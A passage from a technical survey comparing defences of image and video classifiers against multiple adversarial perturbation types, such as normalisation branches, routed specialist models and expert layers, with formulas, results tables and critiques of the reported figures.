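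Here π_k is the detector's probability for branch k, z_k is that branch's output, and G_k is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The temperature τ controls how strongly the largest score dominates. At low temperatures, nearly all the weight goes to one branch, and the noise randomises the choice so that branch k is picked with probability π_k. Lo and Patel describe the function as an approximation to picking one branch, but they set τ to 1, which still mixes the branches considerably. Without the noise, the weights at τ = 1 would equal the detector's probabilities. MultiBN is therefore what this report calls a soft router, with added randomness.

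For training, they add two losses over clean videos and both kinds of attacked video,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\Big[L_{\text{action}}(x+\delta_i) + \lambda\, L_{\text{type}}(x+\delta_i)\Big], \qquad \delta_0 = 0,\ \lambda = 0.1 .$$

The first loss penalises wrong predictions of the action, and the second penalises wrong predictions of the kind of video. The perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ maximise only the first loss.

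Lo and Patel tested four attacks on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 actions. The defences had been trained on two of these attacks. They had not been trained on adversarial framing, which alters a border 10 pixels wide, or on a salt-and-pepper attack, which alters 100 scattered pixels per frame. Each attack ran for only five steps. The table gives the percentage of videos classified correctly, and the union column counts a video only if the network classifies it correctly in its clean form and under all four attacks.

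| Defence | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Framing | Salt-and-pepper | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBN, branch set by hand | 83.7 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 40.7 |
| MultiBN with its detector | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| Averaging | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| Worst-case training | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
| MSD | 70.2 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 56.0 | 0.7 |

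MultiBN has twice the union accuracy of averaging, the best of the single networks. Most of that lead seems to come from framing, where the gap is 25.8 points, compared with about 7 points on each of the two attacks that both methods trained on. On a second network, a 3D Wide ResNet-50, averaging has 3.5% accuracy both against framing and on the union, so framing alone determines its union accuracy. MSD is hardly a useful baseline here because it learned almost no resistance to the rectangle. On HMDB-51, a smaller and harder video dataset, MultiBN's union accuracy is only 5.0%, compared with 1.4% for averaging.

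The top two rows give a rare estimate of how much automatic selection reduces accuracy: 5.9 points on the union and 9.5 points on clean videos. The clean videos aren't attacked, so the loss on them must come from the detector's ordinary mistakes, the mixing of branches or the change in training. The comparison can't separate these causes, because Lo and Patel trained the hand-set version with a different objective.

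The choice of normalisation branch greatly affects robustness, even though the convolutional weights are shared. In the hand-set network, the physical branch correctly classifies 65.6% of videos under the rectangle attack, while the ℓp branch correctly classifies 7.7%.

### Training the four branches

Unlike MultiBN, gated batch normalisation has a separate branch for each norm, and a gate in every normalisation layer instead of one detector for the whole network. A training step goes as follows.

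1. The training program runs ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on a batch of clean images. This gives four batches, including the clean one.
2. It sends each batch through the network with the matching branch switched on in every layer. The ℓ1 batch, for example, uses and updates only the ℓ1 means and variances.
3. In each normalisation layer, the gate looks at the incoming features and estimates the probability of each of the four kinds. A domain-prediction loss penalises it for giving a low probability to the true kind.
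4. A classification loss penalises the network for wrong answers on all four batches.

If B_k is the batch of kind k and g_k(x) is the probability that a gate gives to that kind, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{gate}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sum_{x\in B_k}\log g_k(x), \qquad L_{\text{class}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_k} L\big(f_k(x),\,y\big)$$

where f_k is the network with branch k switched on. The gate loss applies in every gated layer. The training program already knows the right branch, so the gates' outputs play no part in the classification. The gates therefore learn to name the perturbation type, and nothing in the classification loss teaches them which naming mistakes do the most harm. MultiBN's detector does get that signal, because its weights affect the predicted action during training.

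At test time the true kind is unknown. Each gate computes its four probabilities, and the layer normalises the features four times and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(x)\,\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + c}} .$$

Gated batch normalisation applies soft routing in every layer. The gates work independently, so one layer can treat an image mostly as ℓ2-perturbed and the next mostly as ℓ∞-perturbed.

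### What is separate and what is shared

The separate part of the network is very small. A standard ResNet-20 has 19 convolutional layers with 688 channels in total, so each branch stores 1,376 numbers, a mean and a variance per channel. Four branches store 5,504, compared with roughly 270,000 weights in the whole network. These counts exclude the gates. Liu and colleagues count only the means and variances as separate and do not specify whether each branch also has its own scale γ and shift β.

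A branch with its own means and variances can only shift and rescale what the shared filters produce, whereas a specialist model can learn its own filters for edges and textures. The shared filters still have to work for clean images and all three attacks, so any conflict over which filters to learn remains.

### One feature through two branches

The invented channel from earlier shows what a gated layer does to a single number. Suppose the clean branch stores a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the ℓ∞ branch stores a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and a feature has the value 2.4. The constant c is small enough to ignore.

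The clean branch gives (2.4 − 1)/1 = 1.4, and the ℓ∞ branch gives (2.4 − 3)/2 = −0.3. The same response is well above average for a clean image and slightly below average for an attacked one. If the gate gives a probability of 0.2 to clean, 0.8 to ℓ∞ and nothing to the other two, the layer's output is

$$0.2 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times (-0.3) = 0.04 .$$

With a shared scale of 2 and a shift of 0.1, the next layer receives 2 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.18. A hard gate would use only the ℓ∞ branch and pass on 2 × (−0.3) + 0.1 = −0.5.

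For fixed gate probabilities, the weighted sum is equivalent to an ordinary normalisation, here with a mean of about 2.33 and a standard deviation of about 1.67. A soft gate can therefore give each image its own normalisation, anywhere between those of the branches. Each training batch used one branch at full weight, so the shared filters were never trained on the blended inputs they receive at test time.

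Xie and Yuille's results suggest that this mismatch may matter. Ordinary batch normalisation also behaves differently in the two stages, using the batch's statistics in training and stored ones in testing. When they made the stages consistent, accuracy under attack rose by 3.0 points in the network trained only on attacked images and by 1.6 points in the two-branch network. Nobody has measured how the corresponding mismatch affects accuracy in gated batch normalisation.

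### The reported scores

Liu and colleagues tested the design on three collections of images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used the usual radii on CIFAR-10, and 10 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞ on MNIST. The union accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Data | Gated batch normalisation | MSD | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.9 | 38.9 | 30.0 |
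| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 48.7 | 37.9 | 10.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.9 | 5.0 | 33.9 |

The most informative comparison is with Xie and Yuille's two-branch network, to which Liu and colleagues added a learned gate so that it too could run without a person choosing the branch. On Tiny-ImageNet, its union accuracy was 20.0%, 18.9 points below that of the four-branch network. Both networks have gates and a clean branch. They differ mainly in whether the three perturbation types share one set of statistics or have one each, so this comparison comes closer than the one with MSD to testing the effect of separating the types.

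The Tiny-ImageNet results contain a small error. The reported accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone is 38.7%, below the union accuracy of 38.9%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same network and images. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with either baseline.

The CIFAR-10 score of 48.7% is more puzzling. The ResNet-20 that Liu and colleagues trained only for ℓ∞ had 42.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, so even a perfect router in front of their specialists could not have reached that score. The score is also slightly above the 48.1% of Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ specialist, a network about 40 times as large. Training on several types at once may have improved the shared filters, or the attacks may have been too weak against the gated network. The second explanation seems more likely because the network is so small.

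The 10.8-point lead is also uncertain because MSD's score varies widely between papers. The gated network is only 1.7 points ahead of the highest of those scores, which came from a larger network.

### Where the gates go, and how hard they choose

Liu and colleagues also varied which layers had gates and branches, and found that the layers near the input mattered most. This is consistent with the gates being less accurate in deeper layers.

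However, the benefit is unlikely to come from the very first layer, because the branches' statistics barely differed there in the two larger networks. If ResNet-20 is similar, even always choosing the right branch in that layer would change little. The gates make more mistakes in later layers, where the statistics do differ. The benefit presumably comes from early layers where the statistics already differ and the gates can still distinguish the perturbation types.

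Liu and colleagues also compared soft gates with hard ones, and built the method around the soft version. A hard gate applies exactly the normalisation used in training when it picks the right branch, but applies the wrong branch at full weight when it errs. With 19 gates in a row, only about one image in 240 would pass through the correct branch in every layer if each gate were right 75% of the time and errors were independent. The errors are probably correlated, so the true share should be higher, but still small. Soft gates reduce the damage when a gate is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

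### The later version, and a way to avoid routing

The scores above date from the December 2020 version of the paper. Liu and colleagues revised it in August 2023, and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published it in June 2024 as *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-Norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024). The goal in the new abstract is to train a "perturbation-invariant predictor". Each branch is meant to remove the shift and change of scale that its perturbation type causes, so that the following layers receive similar features whatever the attack. The basic design is still a set of normalisation branches with a gated sub-network.

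The phrase describes an aim more than a guarantee. Matching each channel's mean and variance does not make two distributions the same, and some differences remain, since the later gates can still distinguish the perturbation types.

A more recent design uses separate branches in training but needs no router afterwards. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024), clean images pass through an auxiliary set of normalisation layers during training, while adversarial images pass through the main set. At test time the network uses the main set for every image, so there is no gate that could pick the wrong branch or be fooled by an attacker.

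That works because the main branch handles only clean and adversarial images, and training encourages the network to represent both similarly. With three perturbation types, a single test-time branch would have to handle ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images. If it were trained on all three, their statistics would mix again, and if it were trained on one, the other two would be normalised with statistics that do not fit them. Dropping the router would then depend on making the shared features much less sensitive to the perturbation type.

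## How do systems of whole specialised models choose among them?

Some defences keep a complete classifier for each perturbation type and add a small component to choose among them. Each specialist learns its own filters, so these systems avoid the compromise over shared filters that remains in gated batch normalisation. To produce a single answer, a system can pass each image to one specialist, or run all the specialists and either weight their answers or average them equally.

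### PROTECTOR sends each image to one specialist

PROTECTOR, which Maini and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2022, makes one routing decision per image. A perturbation classifier C first gives the image x a score for each perturbation type. The system then passes x to the specialist M for the highest-scoring type and returns that specialist's answer:

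$$k^* = \arg\max_k C_k(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c M_{k^*}(x)_c$$

where k runs over the perturbation types and c over the image classes. Each specialist comes from adversarial training against its own type. The other specialists have no influence on the answer, however confident they are.

The number of specialists doesn't have to match the number of perturbation types. PROTECTOR apparently treats ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks as one group. With Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 specialists, this grouping would not reduce union accuracy in the best case, because their ℓ1 specialist does even better against ℓ2 attacks than against ℓ1 attacks, and the ℓ∞ specialist still limits union accuracy to 48.1%.

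The same figures give a rough idea of how reliable the router must be. Suppose it sends a share e of the ℓ∞ images to the ℓ1 specialist, which keeps 22.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. If those images are no harder than the rest, and the attack suits whichever specialist receives the image, accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks is

$$48.1\,(1-e) + 22.1\,e .$$

This falls to 44.0%, the union accuracy of the best single network, when e is about 0.16. A router that misdirects more than one ℓ∞ image in six would therefore lose the whole advantage. For ℓ1 images, the router could misdirect up to 29% before accuracy fell to 44.0%. The ℓ∞ specialist is only 6.3% accurate against ℓ1 attacks, but the ℓ1 specialist starts from 59.5%. These figures exclude routing mistakes that an attacker provokes.

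Maini and colleagues report that PROTECTOR beats earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. If that means percentage points, it is more than the 4 points that a perfect router could gain with Croce and Hein's specialists. If the earlier defences included MSD, with the 47.0% union accuracy reported in the paper that introduced it, PROTECTOR's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have to be above 52%, and its ℓ∞ specialist would have to be at least that accurate against ℓ∞ attacks. A larger network or a weaker attack could explain the difference. The MNIST gain also calls for caution, because gradient masking has produced misleading scores on that dataset before.

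PROTECTOR also handles perturbations that no norm describes well. Spatial attacks move parts of the image instead of adding noise. Recolouring attacks apply one function to the colours of the whole image, changing similar colours in similar ways and limiting how far any colour moves. Maini and colleagues report large gains in robustness against a mixture of ℓp, spatial and recolouring attacks. Smooth colour changes look quite unlike noise, which should help a router, but the types still overlap because a recolouring that changes every value by less than 8/255 is also a permitted ℓ∞ perturbation.

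### MoRE weights every specialist

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, assembled a more varied pool. Some experts trained on adversarial perturbations of one type and others on weather effects, while a normally trained expert raised accuracy on clean images. A gate assigns weights to the experts for each image. If p_k(c | x) is the probability that expert k gives to class c, a weighted mixture of this kind computes

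$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, p_k(c \mid x),$$

where the weights g_k(x) add up to one.

Each expert first trains separately on its own kind of image. The gate then trains together with the last layer of every expert, again through adversarial training. Cheng and colleagues chose this joint stage to deal with obfuscated gradients, or gradient masking. A gate trained only on attacks against individual experts may switch between them abruptly and give the attacker's algorithm a useless gradient. Joint training runs the attack through the complete system, so the gate also trains on perturbations that exploit its own weaknesses.

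The last layer turns an expert's features into class scores. In a standard ResNet-18 with ten classes, it has only 5,130 of about 11.2 million parameters. Changing this layer does not change the filters, but it can make the expert more or less confident. In a weighted sum, confidence matters as much as correctness, because a wrong expert with a probability of 0.99 can outweigh a right one with 0.55.

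The paper has five versions, four from between April and July 2021 and a fifth from March 2025. The current title calls MoRE "a robust denoising method", which is misleading because the abstract describes a gate that weights classifiers, with no step that removes noise from the image.

### Three ways to combine the same answers

Two invented cases show how selection, learned weighting and plain averaging differ. In the first, an ℓ∞ attacker alters a photograph of a cat. The ℓ∞ specialist classifies it as a cat, but the ℓ1 and ℓ2 specialists classify it as a dog. The gate correctly gives most of its weight to the ℓ∞ specialist. In the second, an ℓ1 attacker alters a photograph of a ship. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 specialists classify it as a ship, but the ℓ∞ specialist classifies it as a plane, and the gate wrongly gives that specialist the most weight. In both cases the remaining probability of 0.05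 goes to other classes.

| | Gate's weight | Cat | Dog | Gate's weight | Ship | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 specialist | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| ℓ2 specialist | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| ℓ∞ specialist | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Selecting one | | 0.80 | 0.15 | | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Learned weighting | | 0.62 | 0.33 | | 0.50 | 0.45 |
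| Plain averaging | | 0.38 | 0.57 | | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Averaging misclassifies the cat because the two specialists fooled by the attack outweigh the one trained for it. Selection gets the cat right but the ship wrong, because the gate narrowly favours the one specialist that is wrong and selection discards the other two. Learned weighting gets both right, but only because its weighting error on the ship was small. If the other two specialists share the remaining weight equally, the mixture classifies the ship as a plane once the ℓ∞ specialist has more than 45% of the weight. On the cat, the mixture is correct only if the ℓ∞ specialist has at least 48%.

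The best rule therefore depends on how many specialists can resist each attack. Averaging works when most of them can, and it has no router for an attacker to fool. Selection works even when only one specialist can resist the attack, if the router finds it. Learned weighting can imitate either rule, but the gate must put most of the weight on one specialist when the others would fail.

### How much the experts overlap

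Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *More or Less (MoL)*, followed up MoRE with a similar system. The experts are first trained separately, then trained together with an aggregator that combines them. Pruning makes the experts smaller by removing some of their weights. The table gives the percentage of Tiny-ImageNet images that each of their full-size experts classified correctly on its own, with PGD as the attack for the three norms.

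| Change to the image | Clean expert | ℓ1 expert | ℓ2 expert | ℓ∞ expert | Fog expert | Snow expert | Rotation expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 10.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 0.9 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 1 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
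| Fog | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 56.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Snow | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| Rotation | 25.7 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 3.0 | 13.2 | 52.3 |

Some routing mistakes in this pool do no harm. Sending an ℓ1 image to the ℓ2 expert even helps slightly, which again suggests that the ℓ1 expert may have been trained against a weak attack. Other mistakes greatly reduce accuracy, because the ℓ1 expert has almost no resistance to ℓ∞ attacks and only the fog expert can handle fog.

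The fog expert can also lower the system's accuracy, because it classifies only 10.0% of clean images correctly. If a router sends 80% of clean images to the clean expert and the rest to the ℓ1 expert, overall accuracy on clean images is about 59.7%. If the rest go to the fog expert instead, it is about 50.8%. The router's own accuracy is 80% in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the router's usefulness when taken alone.

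### What learned weighting achieved

On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues compared MoL with single networks trained on the same norms plus fog, snow and rotation. In the table below, the second column shows the expert trained for each kind of image, pruned to a quarter of its weights. The last two columns show single networks trained with the "max" and "avg" strategies. The ℓp rows again use PGD.

| Change to the image | Matching expert, pruned | MoL, full size | Single network, "max" | Single network, "avg" |
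|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 74.1 |
| ℓ1 | 55.6 | 59.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| ℓ2 | 51.1 | 55.3 | 35.3 | 33.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 49.9 | 50.3 | 35.1 | 24.1 |
| Fog | 89.1 | 29.3 | 25.7 | 24.5 |
| Snow | 72.1 | 39.8 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| Rotation | 82.0 | 43.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |

MoL does at least as well as the matching expert against all three norms, but it loses most of the experts' advantage on fog, snow and rotation. It scores 29.3% on fog, while the pruned snow expert alone scores 29.2%. If the fog attacks had the same strength in both tests, the fog expert in the pool made almost no difference.

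The worked example suggests a reason. Several experts have some resistance to every norm (the pruned ℓ2 expert, for instance, keeps 42.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks), so the mixture can classify correctly even with imprecise weights. Against fog, the gate must give a single expert enough weight to outweigh all the others. The attack may also have found fog patterns that make the gate give the fog expert less weight. Nobody has separated these explanations by measuring the weights under attack.

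After pruning, the clean expert still scores 95.5% on clean images, 9.4 points more than the mixture, but it scores 0% against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A gate that relies on it alone whenever an image looks clean is therefore very risky. Keeping some weight on the robust experts reduces that risk but lowers accuracy on clean images.

In a version of the test that leaves out fog, snow and rotation, MoL's headline score for "all attacks" is 44.2%, against 36.4% for MSD, the best of the single networks. That score cannot be the share of images MoL classifies correctly under every attack in the test, because MoL scores only 33.8% against Gaussian noise, one of the ℓ1 attacks. The "all attacks" row must leave out some attacks or use different images.

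If all the attacks used the same images, MoL's true union accuracy is at most 33.8% and the best single network's is at most 29.8%. These upper bounds differ by 4.0 points instead of 7.8, but the true gap could be larger or smaller because different attacks may succeed on different images.

Random noise did far more damage than PGD, which left MoL with 55.7% accuracy at the same nominal ℓ1 radius of 16. This is odd, because an attack that follows the gradient should do more damage than random changes of the same size. Either the ℓ1 PGD attack was too weak or the noise exceeded the limit. The single networks show the same pattern, so routing is probably not the cause.

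### Adding another perturbation type

A defence made of whole models is fairly easy to extend. The new specialist trains alone, and the existing ones keep what they have learned. The router then needs another output and more training, and MoRE also readjusts the experts' last layers. Cheng and colleagues developed MoRE partly because methods that build several norms into one training attack can include only some perturbation types. MSD, for example, compares ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps from the same added perturbation, but fog and rotation provide no comparable step.

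The CIFAR-10 results support this argument. Adding fog, snow and rotation lowered MoL's accuracy against ℓ∞ PGD attacks from 52.0% to 50.3%. The "max" network fell from 40.3% to 35.1% and the "avg" network from 38.4% to 24.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the "max" network's accuracy on clean images fell from 21.9% to 8.2%, while MoL's fell only from 50.9% to 50.0%. The "max" network recognises so few clean images that it has hardly learned the task, so better training might close part of its gap with MoL.

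A single network can also learn new perturbation types one after another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a way to do this without forgetting the earlier ones. An image's class scores under two different attacks can be no further apart than the sum of their distances from the scores for the clean image. This limits how much the network's loss can differ between the attacks, so the method penalises the distance between clean and attacked scores.

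The researchers tested the penalty on two sequences of four attacks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. On a sequence that included a spatial attack (StAdv) and a recolouring attack, it raised union accuracy by 5.48 points over the same continual training without it. PROTECTOR reported a similar gain, but the baselines and attacks differ, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether one network works better than several. The penalty's gain does show that separate parameters are not the only way to accommodate a new attack type.

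### Later work on choosing among models

Most of the newest designs for several norms, including RoME from Kim and colleagues, put the experts inside one network. Recent work on choosing among whole models tends to address other problems, but some of it is relevant to the same choices.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024) compared mixtures, in which a learned gate weights the experts, with ensembles that combine models by a fixed rule. The models label every pixel of urban and highway traffic scenes. In most cases, the mixtures were more robust, both to perturbations made for one image and to universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image. They were also more robust to attacks made against other models. But the experts did not specialise in different perturbation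 types, so the result doesn't show whether a gate could find the one expert that resists a particular norm.

An attack on the gate can succeed without damaging any of the models it chooses among. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems that pass each input either to a main model or to one of several outside experts. They found that perturbations can send inputs to the wrong expert or overload one expert.

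One response is to make the experts more robust, so that a wrong choice among them does less harm. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that perturbed inputs made the router select a different expert, and that the experts were the most vulnerable part of the system. Its training method penalises changes in an expert's output under attack. Zhang and Wang's rule against weak experts is based on similar reasoning.

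Taken to its limit, this approach would make every specialist a copy of a jointly trained network, leaving the router little to choose between. A moderate version could still help PROTECTOR. With Croce and Hein's figures, if the ℓ1 specialist's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 22.1% to 35%, the router could misdirect 31% of ℓ∞ images instead of 16% before the system lost its advantage over a single network. The ℓ1 specialist has room to lose some accuracy against ℓ1 attacks in return, since its 59.5% is 11 points above the limit that the ℓ∞ specialist sets for the whole system.

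## How do expert layers inside one network divide the work?

A defence that uses a complete classifier for each specialist stores several versions of filters that the specialists could probably share. Two designs from the summer of 2026 keep a single network and split only part of it into experts. RoME adds small corrections to shared weights, while Robust CurveMoE replaces three layers with four parallel versions of each. In both designs, experts that learn together may all learn the same thing, a problem that separately trained specialists avoid. RoME addresses this with its training loss, and Robust CurveMoE by taking its experts from networks that already differ.

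### One expert or a blend

Expert layers can use hard or soft routing, and papers on them usually call the hard version top-1 routing. If h stands for the features that reach the layer, E_k for expert k and π_k(h) for its weight, the two versions compute

$$h' = E_{k^*}(h),\quad k^* = \arg\max_k \pi_k(h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = \sum_k \pi_k(h)\,E_k(h).$$

PROTECTOR and MoRE route each image only once. A network with several expert layers has a router in each, so the choices multiply. With three expert layers, four experts in each and top-1 routing, an image can take 4³ = 64 different routes. *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which studies a single perturbation type, calls these routes pathways.

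Top-1 routing saves computation, but picking a single expert gives the router no useful gradient. Lo and Patel avoided this problem by mixing branches. The usual remedy is to multiply the chosen expert's output by its routing weight, which changes smoothly with the router's scores. Zhang and Wang use top-1 routing in Robust CurveMoE. Their formula omits this weight, and they don't describe another way to train the routers, though their code presumably contains one.

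### Experts as small corrections

In RoME, Kim and colleagues make each expert a low-rank update that adds to the shared weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W. An expert adds to W the product of two much thinner matrices, B_k and A_k. In the usual form of such a mixture, the layer computes

$$h' = \Big(W + \sum_k \pi_k(h)\,B_k A_k\Big)\,h .$$

The matrix A_k reduces the features to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B_k maps them to a correction. If W is a 512 × 512 matrix, it has 262,144 weights. An expert of rank 8 has 8 × 512 weights in each of its two matrices, or 8,192 in total, so four experts increase the number of weights in the layer by an eighth.

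Low-rank updates come from work on adapting large pretrained models to new tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stronger Mixture of Low-Rank Experts for Fine-Tuning Foundation Models*, explain that these updates save storage and speed up training, and that researchers mix several because a single one has limited expressive power. RoME benefits from this limit because the shared matrix W processes every perturbation type and can learn what the types have in common, which leaves the small updates to capture the differences. By contrast, Kim and colleagues report that experts in a naive mixture tend to duplicate the common features.

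A low-rank update can combine channels, which a normalisation branch cannot do. For example, it can subtract from one channel a pattern detected across fifty others. But a rank-r update can combine channels in only r independent ways, whereas a specialist model can replace every filter.

The formula also shows that, in this kind of layer, blending the experts' outputs through soft routing is the same as blending their weights, because multiplying by a matrix is linear. Each image in effect gets its own version of the layer, somewhere between the versions the individual experts would produce. Experts with an activation function such as ReLU inside them lose this property, because the blend of their outputs is generally not the output of any single expert of the same size.

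### Giving the router better evidence

Kim and colleagues also found that the naive mixture's gates learned to route all the perturbation types in nearly the same way, so even experts that could have specialised would have received the same mix of images.

RoME's gates therefore use both local and global features, since one scale may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that a channel has 8 by 8 positions. An ℓ1 attack raises the response at one position by 6.4, and an ℓ∞ attack raises it at all 64 positions by 0.1. Both attacks raise the channel's average by 0.1, so a gate cannot distinguish them from the average alone, but it easily can if it also receives the largest local response.

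Local features have the opposite weakness and can miss faint noise spread across a whole image. If the noise raises every response by 0.1, the rise is hard to detect at one position when responses already vary by 0.5 from place to place. Averaging 64 independent responses reduces this variation to about 0.06, which makes the rise easy to detect. Neighbouring responses in a real network are not independent, so averaging would help less, but such noise is still easier to detect at the global scale.

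### A loss that compares perturbation types

Better evidence helps only if training makes the gates use it. Many mixtures of experts are trained with a load-balancing loss, which penalises using some experts much more than others. That loss does not make the router separate perturbation types. If a router sends half of the ℓ1 images and half of the ℓ∞ images to each of two experts, the load is perfectly balanced even though both types are treated identically.

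RoME instead uses what Kim and colleagues call threat-guided gating diversification, which makes the gates use different experts for different perturbation types. During training, the program can calculate the average weights π̄_p that a gate gives to its experts on images of type p. A simple penalty that would have this effect, given here only as an illustration, adds up the similarity between every pair of types:

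$$L_{\text{div}} = \sum_{p<q} \frac{\bar\pi_p \cdot \bar\pi_q}{\|\bar\pi_p\|_2\,\|\bar\pi_q\|_2} .$$

Each term is 1 when the gate routes two perturbation types identically and 0 when they share no experts. The balanced router above gives the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ pair the maximum penalty of 1.

Completely separating the experts by perturbation type is probably not the best target. Training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations already gives good robustness to ℓ2, so a penalty strong enough to keep ℓ2 images away from the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ experts would waste some of what those experts have learned. RoME can limit this waste because its shared weights still process every image.

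*TaFD* (2026), published a month before RoME, offers some evidence that routing images by perturbation type improves robustness. The method clusters attacks into "threat domains", and a small classifier predicts the domain for each image. That prediction determines which expert processes the image. Each expert has its own learned filter on the image's frequencies. When the researchers removed the domains and the classifier, so that every image went through the same processing, average robust accuracy fell from 31.9% to 26.0%. Accuracy fell from 13.6% to 10.0% against an ℓ∞ attack and from 37.4% to 28.5% against ACE, an attack that changes colours.

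Removing the groups also removed the separate experts, so some of the loss may come from having fewer parameters. Another of their tests bears more directly on how the experts divide the work. If the groups were not matched from one round of training to the next, an attack type could keep moving between experts, which gave them conflicting training signals and prevented any of them from specialising in it.

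Kim and colleagues report that RoME achieves higher union accuracy and accuracy on unperturbed images than the best earlier methods of training against several perturbation types. They also report better robustness to types absent from training. No expert has trained on these types, so the improvement must come from the shared weights or from experts that trained on something similar. The overall gain is not enough to tell which.

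### A path between two robust networks

Robust CurveMoE appeared in August 2026. Zhang and Wang describe it, to the best of their knowledge, as "the first multi-norm adversarial defense specifically designed for MoE architectures", but RoME fits that description and appeared a month earlier. In 2021, MoRE used a gate to weight experts for different norms, although its experts were whole classifiers. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also combines specialised experts, but for attacks that arrive one after another, and it uses an extra network to choose among several routers. Zhang and Wang cite PROTECTOR but wrongly group it with methods that generally put all the objectives into one set of parameters, when it is a system of separate models.

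The new part of Robust CurveMoE is the source of its experts. It relies on mode connectivity, the observation that a path of equally good networks often connects two networks that were trained separately. To follow such a path, one writes all the parameters of each network as a long list, θ₁ for the first and θ₂ for the second. The path is a quadratic Bézier curve,

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

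where ω is a third list of the same length that bends the curve. Every value of t gives a complete network. At t = 0 it is the first network, at t = 1 the second, and at t = 0.5 it consists of a quarter of each endpoint and half of ω. Training changes only ω, while both endpoints stay fixed.

Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, first tested whether an ordinary curve between two robust networks would preserve robustness. They trained one PreResNet-110 against ℓ∞ perturbations and another against ℓ2 perturbations, each for 150 epochs (passes through the training images), then trained a curve between them for 50 epochs on clean images. The networks along the curve had low accuracy against both attacks. A curve that is good for clean images can evidently pass through networks with little robustness, even when both ends are robust.

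Wang and colleagues' solution, robust mode connectivity, trains the curve on attacked images. Each step draws a random t, builds the corresponding network, attacks it with MSD and adjusts ω to reduce the loss. With this change, they found paths with high accuracy against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The defender deploys only the best network on the path, so no router is needed. A second phase repeats the process with promising networks from earlier paths as new endpoints.

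Wang and colleagues judge each network by its accuracy against the hardest perturbation type. They say this measures essentially the same thing as union accuracy, although the two can differ by several points.

### What changes along the curve

Like *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024), Robust CurveMoE connects an ℓ1-trained network to an ℓ∞-trained one. Zhang and Wang train the curve with MSD on the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, networks near the ℓ1 end did best against ℓ1 attacks and those near the ℓ∞ end did best against ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks peaked at two points in between, so the curve supplied good ℓ2 networks even though neither endpoint was trained against ℓ2 attacks.

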